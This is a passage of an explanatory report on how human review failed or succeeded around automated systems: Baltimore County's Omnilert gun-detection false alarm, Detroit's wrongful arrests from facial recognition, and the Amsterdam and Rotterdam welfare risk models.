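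Omnilert's defense covers detection and the first review, but the worst failure came afterward. Omnilert presumably designed the message and video link that made the cancellation easy to miss. The school system decided what principals should do with an alert, and the police decided how their officers responded. Even if everything up to the cancellation worked as intended, the design was inadequate because it let people act on an alert after staff had cancelled it.

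The school system agreed with Omnilert that the technology had worked and attributed the problem to its own procedures. Officials said the principal had contacted the police officer without knowing the security office had cleared the incident, and that administrators were expected to work directly with central safety staff. GovTech's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy* reported that week that Superintendent Myriam Rogers defended the use of the system.

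This account fits the timeline better than the vendor's short statement, but it puts too much of the blame on the principal. The inspector general found weaknesses in the school system's procedures that let staff pass cancelled alerts to police as possible active threats. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief who had called for a review, told The Banner that there are "multiple failure points" when something very bad happens.

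### The reviews and the new training

On 28 October 2025, the school system, the police department and Jones published a joint statement on their review. They promised reminders about Omnilert in the annual scenario-based safety training, told administrators to take concerns directly to senior school officials, and said the police would remind school officers of the after-hours procedure. They also referred to "existing protocols" that staff needed to follow.

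The inspector general couldn't establish how well staff had learned those protocols. Officials told investigators that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but they supplied no attendance logs. The inspector general found that the school system had held only a few meetings on the alerts and had given no individual training. The principal may still have been trained, but the school system couldn't show that the people receiving alerts knew whom to call. That is a basic thing to record for a system that can bring armed police to a school.

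The inspector general made three main recommendations:

- review how many people receive alerts;
- have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees the alert in the same format;
- train school executives and police on the notification procedures twice a year.

The app should make it easier to see whether an alert is still active, though somebody could still forward a screenshot. Training could teach staff to include the alert's current status with any image they pass on. Staff won't learn the harder skill of spotting a gun in a blurry picture from reminders about whom to call.

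The school system said it would adopt the recommendations. It retrained all administrators in November 2025, and police staff also took part in retraining. The inspector general had recommended sessions twice a year, but the school system's statement to WMAR described only reminders in the annual safety training. It is also unclear whether fewer people now receive each alert.

A drill would test the changes better than an attendance log. The safety office could send a clearly marked test alert, cancel it two minutes later, and ask every recipient five minutes after that whether the alert was still active. If two of 15 people answered incorrectly, the office could contact them and check what their phones had displayed. The drill should include school police officers and dispatchers, because they can still pass on or respond to a cancelled alert after the school has finished dealing with it.

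Police went to Parkville High School on 7 November 2025 after another Omnilert alert, according to Gwilliam (2025, *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun shuts down*). They moved students while searching the building and found no threat. The principal called the search precautionary. If staff couldn't rule out a gun, a search may well have been the right response, so the incident isn't evidence that the retraining had failed.

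Whether racial bias played a part is also less settled than headlines about the inspector general's report suggest. The office found no bias and noted that the software analyzes moving objects without considering race or gender. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes that race played a part. Software that doesn't use race can still make more errors for some groups, for example if cameras show objects less clearly against darker skin. To test for this, the school system would have to compare how often the software wrongly flags students of different races filmed in similar conditions.

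### The lawsuit and the position in late 2026

Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. Their claims include unlawful searches, negligence and false imprisonment. They seek damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or comparable systems until there are adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. Omnilert, the school system and the county police declined to discuss the litigation with Raw Story. The school system still stood by the technology two days after the students sued, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

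The students' lawyers have also proposed changes for schools and police elsewhere. *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, recommends logging cancellations automatically in the police dispatch system, requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers, and telling those officers when a call began with an AI alert. The lawyers are arguing one side of a case, but the dispatch check is a good idea whoever wins. It would have given the police a chance to catch the Kenwood error even though the principal had missed the cancellation.

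They also recommend that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This recommendation needs more care, because the safety staff could cancel an alert about a real gun. A principal with new evidence should be able to call the police at once, provided the dispatcher also learns that staff cancelled the earlier alert and why.

*Current Reports*, from the Maryland Office of the Inspector General for Education, has entries from August to November 2026 but no follow-up on Omnilert. The school system's three-year, $2.6 million contract with Omnilert ends in 2027. If the school system renews it, it could require the company to replace the images at the original link with a cancellation notice, ask recipients to confirm that they have seen it, and record who hasn't. With these measures at Kenwood, the safety office would have had 11 minutes to reach the principal before she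 contacted the police officer.

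## Facial recognition in Detroit: an audit of past cases and new training

In Baltimore County, staff recognized the error within two minutes, but their correction got lost. About ten people handled a wrong face match before Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020, and none of them stopped the arrest. His was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face match, according to *Williams v. City of Detroit* by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU, a civil rights organization, helped represent him in a lawsuit against the city, and in the 2024 settlement Detroit agreed to limit how police use face searches, train its detectives and audit earlier cases.

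### From a photo to a list of candidates

A face search starts with a probe image, which is a photo of an unknown person, often a still from a security camera. Software finds the face and turns it into a template, a mathematical description of its features. It compares this template with those of known people and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then lists candidates, usually with the highest score at the top.

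King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, written for Williams's lawyers, explains that each algorithm has its own scoring scale and that no score counts as a match in all of them. The score is also not the probability that two photos show the same person. An agency can set a threshold below which the system shows no candidates. Raising it excludes more people who merely look similar but also hides more true matches.

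The Michigan State Police ran the search in Williams's case. Each of the two algorithms in its main system returned either 243 candidates or none. The probe image showed one man, so nearly all the candidates had to be wrong, or all of them if the database had no photo of him. A person therefore has to decide whether any candidate is worth investigating. On San José's form, this would count as approval before action, because the software can't arrest anyone.

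### How the match passed every check

On 2 October 2018, a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The security footage was dark, and a baseball cap hid part of his face. Five months later, a detective asked the police department's Crime Intelligence Unit for a face search, and the unit passed the request to the state police.

The state used a platform from the vendor DataWorks Plus, which ran algorithms from two other companies, Rank One Computing and NEC. The algorithms searched about 49 million images, including driver's license and arrest photos. An expired license photo of Williams came ninth on Rank One's list, but he wasn't on NEC's list. Neither algorithm returned his current license photo, which was also in the database. A separate FBI search found no candidates. Algorithms can miss true matches, so these results didn't clear Williams, but they were good reasons to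 doubt the match.

The table shows what happened next. It combines King's report with the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which presents Williams's side of the case.

| Who | What they did | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| State police analyst | Chose Williams from the candidates | The conflicting lists; eight facial features that the analyst recorded as hidden or unclear |
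| State police supervisor | Approved the choice four minutes after receiving it | A fresh look at the other candidates |
| Detroit police analyst | Forwarded the result | Comparing the two faces, which nobody in the unit did |
| Detectives | Arranged a photo lineup and requested a warrant | Checking where Williams was during the theft |
| Sergeant | Signed the warrant request | Experience of investigations, which the sergeant, who worked in timekeeping, lacked |
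| Prosecutor and magistrate | Authorized the warrant | The store video, which the detective hadn't sent them |

Officials who handled the case later had less information but saw a more confident conclusion. The state's report included a warning in capital letters that the result was only a lead, but it omitted the similarity score and the other candidates. The detective then described the result as "a hit" in the warrant request, without mentioning the poor image or that the person who picked Williams from the lineup hadn't witnessed the theft. A magistrate who reads that both a computer and a person identified the suspect has little reason to refuse the warrant.

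Police arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the store image, he held it next to his face, and they realized he was a different man. Prosecutors dismissed the charge two weeks after the arrest. That July, Police Chief James Craig called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

### Why the lineup repeated the error

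A second check is independent of the first if its errors have different causes. Phone records that place a suspect in another town are an independent check on a face match because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like. A lineup is not independent, because if the software has picked an innocent person who resembles the culprit, a witness may well pick the same person for the same reason.

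A photo lineup mixes one suspect with several fillers, people police know are innocent. Witnesses who guess often choose a filler, so police know not to rely on them. Kovera (2023), in *Report on Eyewitness Identification Issues*, also written for Williams's lawyers, explains why this safeguard failed. Software had selected Williams from millions of photos because he resembled the thief, while a detective had taken the fillers from a collection of saved photos. Williams was therefore probably the best match in the lineup, whether or not he was guilty.

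In an experiment by Megreya and Burton (2008), which Kovera cites, participants could look at a live person and ten photos at the same time. When one of the photos showed that person, 67% picked it. When none did, 38% still picked someone.

Suppose police hold 100 lineups with these success rates, and half of the suspects are guilty. Witnesses identify about 33 of the 50 guilty suspects. In the 50 lineups with an innocent suspect, they pick somebody about 19 times. If all ten photos are equally plausible, only about two of those picks fall on the suspect, so about 5% of the suspects they identify are innocent. In the worst case, the suspect is the only lookalike and attracts all 19 picks, which raises the figure to 36%. A lineup built from a face search pushes the result toward that worst case.

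The Williams lineup had other faults. A security contractor who had only watched the store video compared the photos with a still from it, so she relied on the same poor footage as the software. She knew that facial recognition had already produced a suspect. She took seven minutes to choose, and the lead detective, who knew which photo showed Williams, stayed in the room.

Better evidence was available. According to the complaint, a salesperson had spoken with the thief face to face for about 25 seconds, though Shinola was reluctant to make its employees appear in court. Police also had a license plate from other thefts that the detective linked to the same man, and the plate had no connection to Williams. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft.

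The same detective had used a face search and a lineup in the case of Michael Oliver, whom police arrested in July 2019 for an assault and theft. Oliver had many tattoos on his arms, but the complaint alleges that the victim's video clearly showed a culprit without them. Oliver spent three days in custody before prosecutors dropped the case.

In September 2019, Detroit restricted face searches to violent crimes and home invasions and required a second examiner and a supervisor to review each match. Craig later said he was convinced this policy would have prevented Williams's arrest, and he was probably right, since shoplifting would no longer have qualified for a search. But the policy didn't prevent the February 2023 arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking.

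Only a face search and a lineup that included her linked Woodruff to the crime, according to the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024). The investigating officer realized the mistake on first seeing her in custody. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, saying the victim had not appeared in court (Insurance Journal, 2023).

Detroit's policy already prohibited arrests based on a face match alone. The lineup seemed to provide the further evidence required, but it repeated the software's mistake. In a letter on Maryland's policy, the ACLU of Maryland argues that such rules don't prevent wrongful arrests unless they state that a lineup following a face search is not independent evidence.

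### What the settlement allows

After Woodruff's case became public, Police Chief James White banned photo lineups that included images derived from face searches. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition* (2023) also required written approval from two commanders before an arrest or warrant request that followed a match. The lineup ban wouldn't have protected Williams, because the detective used his current license photo instead of the expired one the search had returned. The contractor therefore saw a different picture of the same lookalike.

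The settlement closes this gap. Under the rules attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

- police may search only with a still image, and only when investigating a homicide, sexual assault, robbery, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion;
- a second examiner and a supervisor must sign off on a lead before the detective receives it;
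- before a photo lineup, a supervisor must ensure that reliable evidence other than the face search links the suspect to the crime;
- only someone who saw the culprit in person may view the lineup, and the officer who presents it must not know which photo shows the suspect;
- police may not make an arrest or request a warrant based only on a face match and a lineup.

The most valuable requirements are those for evidence besides the facial recognition match, before the lineup and again before the arrest. They would have stopped the cases against Williams and Woodruff even if every reviewer had agreed with the match.

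The second examiner is a weaker safeguard, although EU law also relies on two-person verification for some biometric systems. Slides on the website of Courthouse Libraries BC suggest asking whether the second reviewer knew the first one's decision. Detroit's rules don't require the examiners to work separately. If the second examiner sees only the probe image and the chosen candidate, as the state supervisor did with Williams, automation bias and deference to a colleague can both make approval more likely. The unit could instead give the second examiner the whole candidate list, without marking the first examiner's choice, and check whether the two agree.

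The lead report must now accompany any warrant request. It must include the original probe image, any edits, and anything that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light or a hidden face. It must also state how many other photos of the candidate are in the database and when they were taken. In Williams's case, the detective and the magistrate would have learned about the newer license photo. But the form has no field for rank or similarity score, so they still wouldn't have known that he was ninth on one list and missing from another.

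Detroit also paid Williams $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The city didn't admit liability. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the police department may not weaken the new protections for four years.

### Training for detectives

The complaint alleges that the detective in the Williams case had no training in facial recognition, lineups or warrant requests when he took the job. It also alleges that Detroit gave new detectives no formal training from at least 2017 to 2020. Officers had to read new policies, but only had to tick a box to confirm they had done so.

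The settlement requires training for newly hired or promoted detectives and new sergeants and lieutenants, and yearly training for all sworn officers. Detectives, investigators and their supervisors in precinct units that use face searches get a more detailed course, which a trained examiner must teach. It covers how a search works, which databases it uses, how to read the lead report, and how lighting, angle and image quality affect accuracy. It also covers research showing that the technology is less accurate for people with darker skin.

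Detectives must now affirm that they have completed the course each time they request a search, and the Crime Intelligence Unit must reject the request if they don't. This is better than having them affirm it only once, but it still relies on the detective's word unless the unit checks the training records.

The department had until June 2025 to train the staff then in those precinct units, except people on long-term leave. Its weekly reports on facial recognition contain no completion figures, and no public results show whether the course improved detectives' decisions. One way to find out would be to give detectives old case files, some with only a match and a lineup, and ask which justify a warrant.

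The examiners get separate training. At a police board meeting in April 2025, a board member asked how long they train to identify faces. The answer was three days, followed by FBI approval, according to live notes by Ziyad (2025). Three days may be enough to learn the software and the rules. A test with known matches and non-matches could show whether it is enough to learn to judge a blurry face.

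### The audit of cases since 2017

The audit is much more specific than the "occasional" retrospective reviews on San José's forms. The police department's Civil Rights Division had to use a log of face searches, which began on 22 February 2017, to find every case up to 10 August 2023 in which a lead preceded an arrest or a warrant. For each case, the auditors had to determine whether police had held a lineup, whether they had another reason to arrest the person, and what independent evidence supported the arrest or warrant. If there was no independent evidence, the department had to notify the prosecutor.

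The settlement allowed 180 days for the audit, so it was due around the end of 2024. In April 2026, a police spokesperson told the local news outlet BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but couldn't immediately provide a summary of the findings, which don't appear to be public.

The number of cases could be large. In 2020 alone, about 69 of the department's 115 searches (60%) produced a possible match, though police won't have made an arrest after each one. The settlement doesn't require the department to publish the audit or notify the people it arrested. Without the results, residents can't tell how many arrests relied on a match and a lineup, how many cases the department referred to prosecutors, or whether anyone still has a conviction that needs review. People who never learned that a face search led to their arrest may not know to challenge it.

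Even if published, the audit wouldn't show how often police arrested the wrong person, because an arrest can be correct without independent evidence or mistaken despite it. It also leaves out matches that didn't lead to an arrest or warrant, so it can't show how often the searches pointed to the wrong person. Because the police department reviewed its own files, an outside lawyer should check at least a sample of the cases where the auditors found enough evidence.

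### Far fewer searches

Detroit's use of face searches has fallen sharply. The table combines BridgeDetroit's figures with those in the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025, 2026).

| Period | Searches | Searches that produced a lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | About 69 |
| 2023 | About 100 | Not given |
| 2024 | 28 | Not given |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 January to 15 February 2026 | 0 | 0 |

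The department attributes the decline to the stricter rules. The police chief reported to the board in April 2025 that violent crime was also falling, but this is unlikely to explain a 91% drop in two years.

The share of searches that produced a lead also fell, from 60% in 2020 to one of nine in 2025. Examiners may be rejecting weak matches that their predecessors would have passed on. Another possible reason is that Detroit's staff can search only arrest photos and need the state police to search driver's licenses. The nine searches in 2025 are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

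All nine searches in 2025 were for Black men. When a board member asked why about 90% of probe images showed Black people, the department answered that Detroit is a majority African American city. The city's demographics may explain much of the figure, but they also mean any higher error rate for darker skin would affect most of Detroit's searches.

The department says the technology provides leads in serious cases and that trained people check the results. It also told the board that its policy is among the most restrictive. The state police argue that a ban would force examiners to compare images manually, which would slow investigations and put the public at greater risk. A lead can be valuable when a killer's face is on camera and nobody recognizes it.

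ACLU attorney Ramis Wadood praised Detroit's new rules as among the best in the nation but told BridgeDetroit that police should run no facial recognition searches, because the technology is unreliable, especially for people with darker skin. After Woodruff's arrest, the ACLU of Michigan accused the department of hiding its misuse of the technology and leaving people to expose it case by case. Because the audit is unpublished, it does little to address that criticism.

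The new rules address much of the risk of wrongful arrest, so the case for keeping the tool now depends largely on how many crimes it helps solve. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often a search has led to an arrest or conviction. Yet the settlement's rules require an annual report that evaluates the technology and includes the number of cases in which it assisted. With nine searches a year, staff could track each outcome by hand.

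## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a city builds and tests its own welfare model

Unlike Detroit's police, Amsterdam measured its model's accuracy before deciding whether to adopt it. The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to identify welfare applications that needed further review. It tested the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023 and then dropped it. City staff built the model, so no vendor could withhold the training data, and the city could correct an output, change the model or switch it off without outside approval.

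Amsterdam had good reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who received childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organizations.

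### How an application got its score

When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to the investigations department. The city wanted Smart Check to take over this first screening. The model used 15 data points, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. Its developers left out gender, nationality and age. They also avoided postal codes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity.

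Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each data point. In training, it learns a curve for each one, such as how the risk changes with the applicant's assets. It refines the curves in many small steps, each of which corrects part of the remaining error. A standard formula then turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

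Suppose an applicant gets +0.5 for assets, −0.3 for earlier benefits and +0.2 for the number of addresses, and the other contributions cancel out. The total is 0.4, which gives a score of 0.60. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so it would flag this one. Without the contribution from the addresses, the score would be 0.55 and the application would pass. An employee can see that the addresses pushed the score over the threshold and look for an innocent explanation, such as a stay with relatives after a divorce.

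Such an explanation shows how the model reached its score, but the score can still be wrong. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the investigators' mistakes. The city admitted that its labels for these cases were open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

City employees, not the model, decided whether someone got benefits. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the national Dutch Algorithm Register, describes three steps after the model flagged an application. An enforcement employee checked whether the application deserved investigation. If it did, a colleague investigated and gave advice, and an employee of the income department made the decision. Income staff could also refer an application that the model hadn't flagged. On San José's form, this process would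 count as approval before action, at least for the decision on benefits.

### What the city wanted and who had a say

The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It also wanted less bias and better results than caseworkers achieved alone. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reports that the aim was to keep people out of debt, not to catch as many fraudsters as possible, because applicants who receive too much have to pay it back. The city projected that the model would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save the city €2.4 million a year.

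City data scientists built and tested the model, and investigators judged whether its flags were correct. The consulting firm Deloitte, the city's data protection officer and the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission reviewed and approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, did not approve it.

Staff presented the plan to the council in the fall of 2021 and met with it twice more. In March 2022, the council advised the city to stop. It argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's data through an algorithm was disproportionate. It also considered it discriminatory to use age and objected to the lack of democratic control, according to openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform for the city. The 3% figure covers only fraud, but Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so the council and the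 city were partly counting different things.

The city removed age and some other data points but continued with the project. The recipients could therefore influence the design but not whether the city used the model, the same weakness Young and Kneese found in community assessments like San José's. Elected politicians had little more say at this stage. City council members learned of the project in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

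### The first model and the choice of a fairness measure

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results in May 2022 were poor. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

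These comparisons depend on how the city counts wrong flags. The table converts Lighthouse Reports' percentages for the original model into numbers of people. About half the people in these figures deserved investigation, a much larger share than among ordinary applicants, so the table is more useful for understanding the measures than for estimating how many people a city would flag.

| Out of 1,000 people in each group | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
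|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 530 | 346 |
| Wrongly flagged | 177 | 137 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 33% | 40% |
| People who didn't need investigating | 403 | 530 |
| Share of those people who were wrongly flagged | 44% | 26% |

The model flagged more non-Dutch people than Dutch people, and wrongly flagged more of them. Non-Dutch people who had done nothing wrong were also much more likely to be flagged than Dutch people who had done nothing wrong. But a larger share of the flags on Dutch people was wrong, so different measures could be used to argue that the model was biased against either group.

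Amsterdam chose to equalize the number of wrongly flagged people per 1,000 applicants in each group, because needless investigations are harmful and it wanted every group to bear an equal share of that harm. This is a sensible choice, but people who don't need investigating can still be more likely to be flagged in one group than in the other. If the model wrongly flagged 150 people per 1,000 applicants in both groups, it would flag 150 of the 403 non-Dutch people who didn't need investigating (37%) and 150 of the 530 such Dutch people (28%). As long as the share of people who deserve investigation differs between the groups, a model that wrongly flags anyone can't equalize both measures.

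### Reweighting the training data

To reduce the bias, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more weight to those who hadn't. For Western applicants they did the opposite.

Suppose the training data contains 100 people from each group, and 60 of the non-Western applicants but 40 of the Western ones deserved investigation. The team could count each of those 60 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western applicants as 1.25 cases, so that both sets add up to 50. If it also reversed the weights for Western applicants, the weighted data would show no overall link between nationality and the need for investigation.

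The correction worked on the measure the city had chosen. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. But the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were still at a disadvantage, and the gap between parents and other applicants grew. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch people in how often a flag was wrong also grew.

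Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group but still treat migrant women, or migrant women in certain neighborhoods, unfairly. Such bias is hard to detect because each smaller group contains fewer people. If the model wrongly flags six of 40 migrant women, for example, the city can't tell whether 15% is the model's usual error rate for them or the result of chance.

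### The live pilot

The city then piloted the model on new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city's register entry dates the pilot from April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports puts it between June and August.

The bias returned, but against different groups. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports also found bias against applicants with children, which the city hadn't tested for. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs.

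| | Caseworkers | First model | Reweighted model before the pilot | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality with more wrong flags | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Almost equal | Dutch |
| Gender with more wrong flags | Women | Men, by 14% | Men, about as before | Women, by 22% |
| Performance compared with caseworkers | | More bias against vulnerable groups | 20% more accurate in internal tests | More flags, about as often right |

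The threshold was probably part of the problem. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Suppose a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance of deserving investigation in the training data, where half the people did. If only 7% of real applicants do, and nothing else differs, the same score means a chance of about 9%, because the odds fall from 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, to 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or 0.096. A threshold of 0.56, which sounds like "more likely than not", would then send many people to investigators for little reason.

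The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold, but the change in bias is harder to explain. The mix of applicants may have changed, or the reweighting may have overcorrected. Investigators may also have judged cases differently than before. Because they decide which flags were wrong, a change in their standards can look like a change in the model.

The gap could also be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men (80) and 12.2% of the women (98), a rate 22% higher for women. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, that would fall to about one time in 30. A 22% gap in a pilot of this size is therefore a serious warning, but not proof of bias.

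Accounts of the pilot also conflict. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has stronger evidence on performance because it published results by group. But it relied on the city to run the tests on confidential data, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures.

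Accounts also differ on what the caseworkers did during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so nobody could compare the two directly. The person in the Pulitzer Center's account may have been the enforcement employee who checked the applications the model flagged. If so, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

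### Why the city stopped, and what it cost

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. The city had required that the model not discriminate, and the team couldn't guarantee that it didn't. Earlier that month, De Zwart had recommended stopping the pilot, arguing that the city hadn't shown enough benefit to justify the risk. The council agreed to the alderman's decision in April 2024.

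Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. That was realistic, because the city would have needed about 3,200 men and 3,200 women, four times as many applicants as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 10% and 12.2%. At the pilot's pace, collecting them would have taken a year or more. In the meantime, the model would have sent more people to investigators without good reason.

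The city could have avoided much of this conflict by running another trial in which the model's flags had no consequences. Caseworkers would have screened new applications as usual while the reweighted model scored them in the background. Investigators could then have reviewed a sample of both sets of flags on paper, without knowing the source of each flag. This would have compared the model and the caseworkers on the same applications without anyone being investigated because of an untested correction.

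The city estimated that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The total is uncertain because existing teams did much of the work. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, recalled discussing with a colleague whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact people personally.

Stopping Smart Check also meant returning to screening by caseworkers, which the city had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, pointed out that this, too, was a choice to use a biased process. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

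The alderman was right to stop Smart Check, because the pilot had produced more investigations without better results. But caseworkers couldn't meet a requirement to rule out discrimination with certainty either. A better rule would set criteria before the pilot starts, such as the largest acceptable gap between groups and the number of applications needed to measure it, and apply the same criteria to caseworkers.

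Even so, the pilot was a thorough retrospective review. The city compared the model's outputs with what investigators found, broke the errors down by group and had an official who was willing to act on the results. It could also fall back on caseworkers, who had been doing the screening until shortly before.

The Dutch Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes the claims that the model assesses applications better than staff and treats most groups more equally. Those claims date from before the pilot, so they would mislead a city looking there for a model to copy.

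### Did human investigation protect applicants?

The three human steps gave applicants reasonable protection against losing benefits because of a wrong score. An investigator had to find an actual problem, and a different employee made the decision. The city also planned work instructions and training to counter automation bias.

They did much less to protect people from the investigation itself. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city and former fraud investigator, said that more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, and that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

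Suppose caseworkers flag 70 of 1,000 applications and half of the flags are wrong. The city then investigates 35 people needlessly. If a model flags 100 with the same share of errors, that number rises to 50. The 15 additional people have to hand over their bank statements or let an official into their home, even if the employee who makes the final decision gets every case right.

Only the first employee could prevent this, by rejecting a bad flag before anyone contacted the applicant. The register entry doesn't include how many flags that employee rejected, although this is the most useful number for judging whether the check worked. The city could also have tested the check by mixing unflagged applications with the flagged ones. If the employee had approved investigations for both at a similar rate, the check would have been little more than a formality.

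The employee also needs to know enough about the applicant to recognize a bad flag. *The Digital Welfare State*, Kersing's 2026 doctoral thesis on Rotterdam's welfare services, describes how digital systems have changed this work. Potential recipients used to start with a conversation and now start with an online form. Much of the later contact consists of collecting information, filling gaps and correcting mistakes in the data. Staff still meet people, but data systems now play a leading role in decisions. A caseworker who has read an applicant's form but never spoken to her has little more information than the model, and may not know why she has had four addresses in two years.

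Kersing also quotes Mrs. Ceylan, a welfare recipient who told a Rotterdam council committee in 2021 that three employees at a time search people's homes, going through every room and even the laundry basket. Having people carry out the investigation did not reassure her, because she was complaining about how those people behaved.

The harm from a wrong flag therefore depends on what the city does next. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) sets out an independent committee's advice on using risk profiles to select welfare recipients for a new check. The committee considered profiling less risky when the check helps people correct mistakes than when it treats them as suspects. De Zwart suggested going further and building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied; anyone it flagged wrongly would get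 an unnecessary letter.

### Rotterdam: a contractor's model that the city took over

Rotterdam used a risk model for several years before anyone outside the city examined it closely. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version in 2017 and promised "unbiased citizen outcomes", according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). Accenture's contract ended in 2018, and the city took over development of what the firm later called a "startup model". The model ranked about 30,000 people who already received welfare, and each year the city investigated roughly 1,000 of those with the highest scores.

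Accenture's role doesn't explain all the faults. Rotterdam developed a new version every year, and the one that journalists later tested dates from 2020. The city had the code, the training data and the model itself, far more than the US cities that Johnson and colleagues interviewed usually got from their vendors. It still didn't fully understand this material. For half the people in the data, the native language field contained a 0, and the city didn't know what that meant.

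The model used 315 variables, 54 of them subjective judgments by caseworkers. It converted any written comment to a 1 and an empty field to a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as the opposite remark. The caseworkers' manual didn't mention that the model used their notes, so staff were influencing who would be investigated without knowing it. The training data included only 52 people under 27, when about 880 would have reflected their share of recipients, yet youth raised the score more than anything else.

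The city could have found several of these problems itself. Its code included a test for whether the model flagged certain groups too often, but Lighthouse Reports learned that staff had never used it. Staff did run similar checks, found that some groups were overrepresented and removed some variables, but kept using the model. The city's evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than random selection. If checks of 100 random cases found problems in 20, checks of 100 cases selected by the model would find them in about 30, a modest gain for a system that used so much personal information.

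van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have recognized the bias before using the model simply by examining its variables. This is convincing for language skills and neighborhood, which are obvious stand-ins for ethnicity. Amsterdam's experience shows that it isn't enough, however, because Smart Check left out the most obvious ones and still produced unequal results.

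The first warnings about Rotterdam's model came from an internal audit in February 2021 and a report that April by the city's court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam. Both called for more openness about the model and better protection against bias. The court's summary, *gekleurde technologie*, found that responsibility for the model was poorly organized, that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices, and that the city didn't evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods. Rotterdam suspended the model later that year.

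In March 2023, journalists published a detailed account of how the model worked. After almost two years of requests, they had obtained the code and the model, plus training data that the city had disclosed by accident. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Re-examining benefit recipients* shows that Rotterdam hadn't used the algorithm since early 2022, although van Schie and colleagues write that the city dropped it after this investigation. The journalists' main contribution was to let outsiders check what the auditors had warned about.

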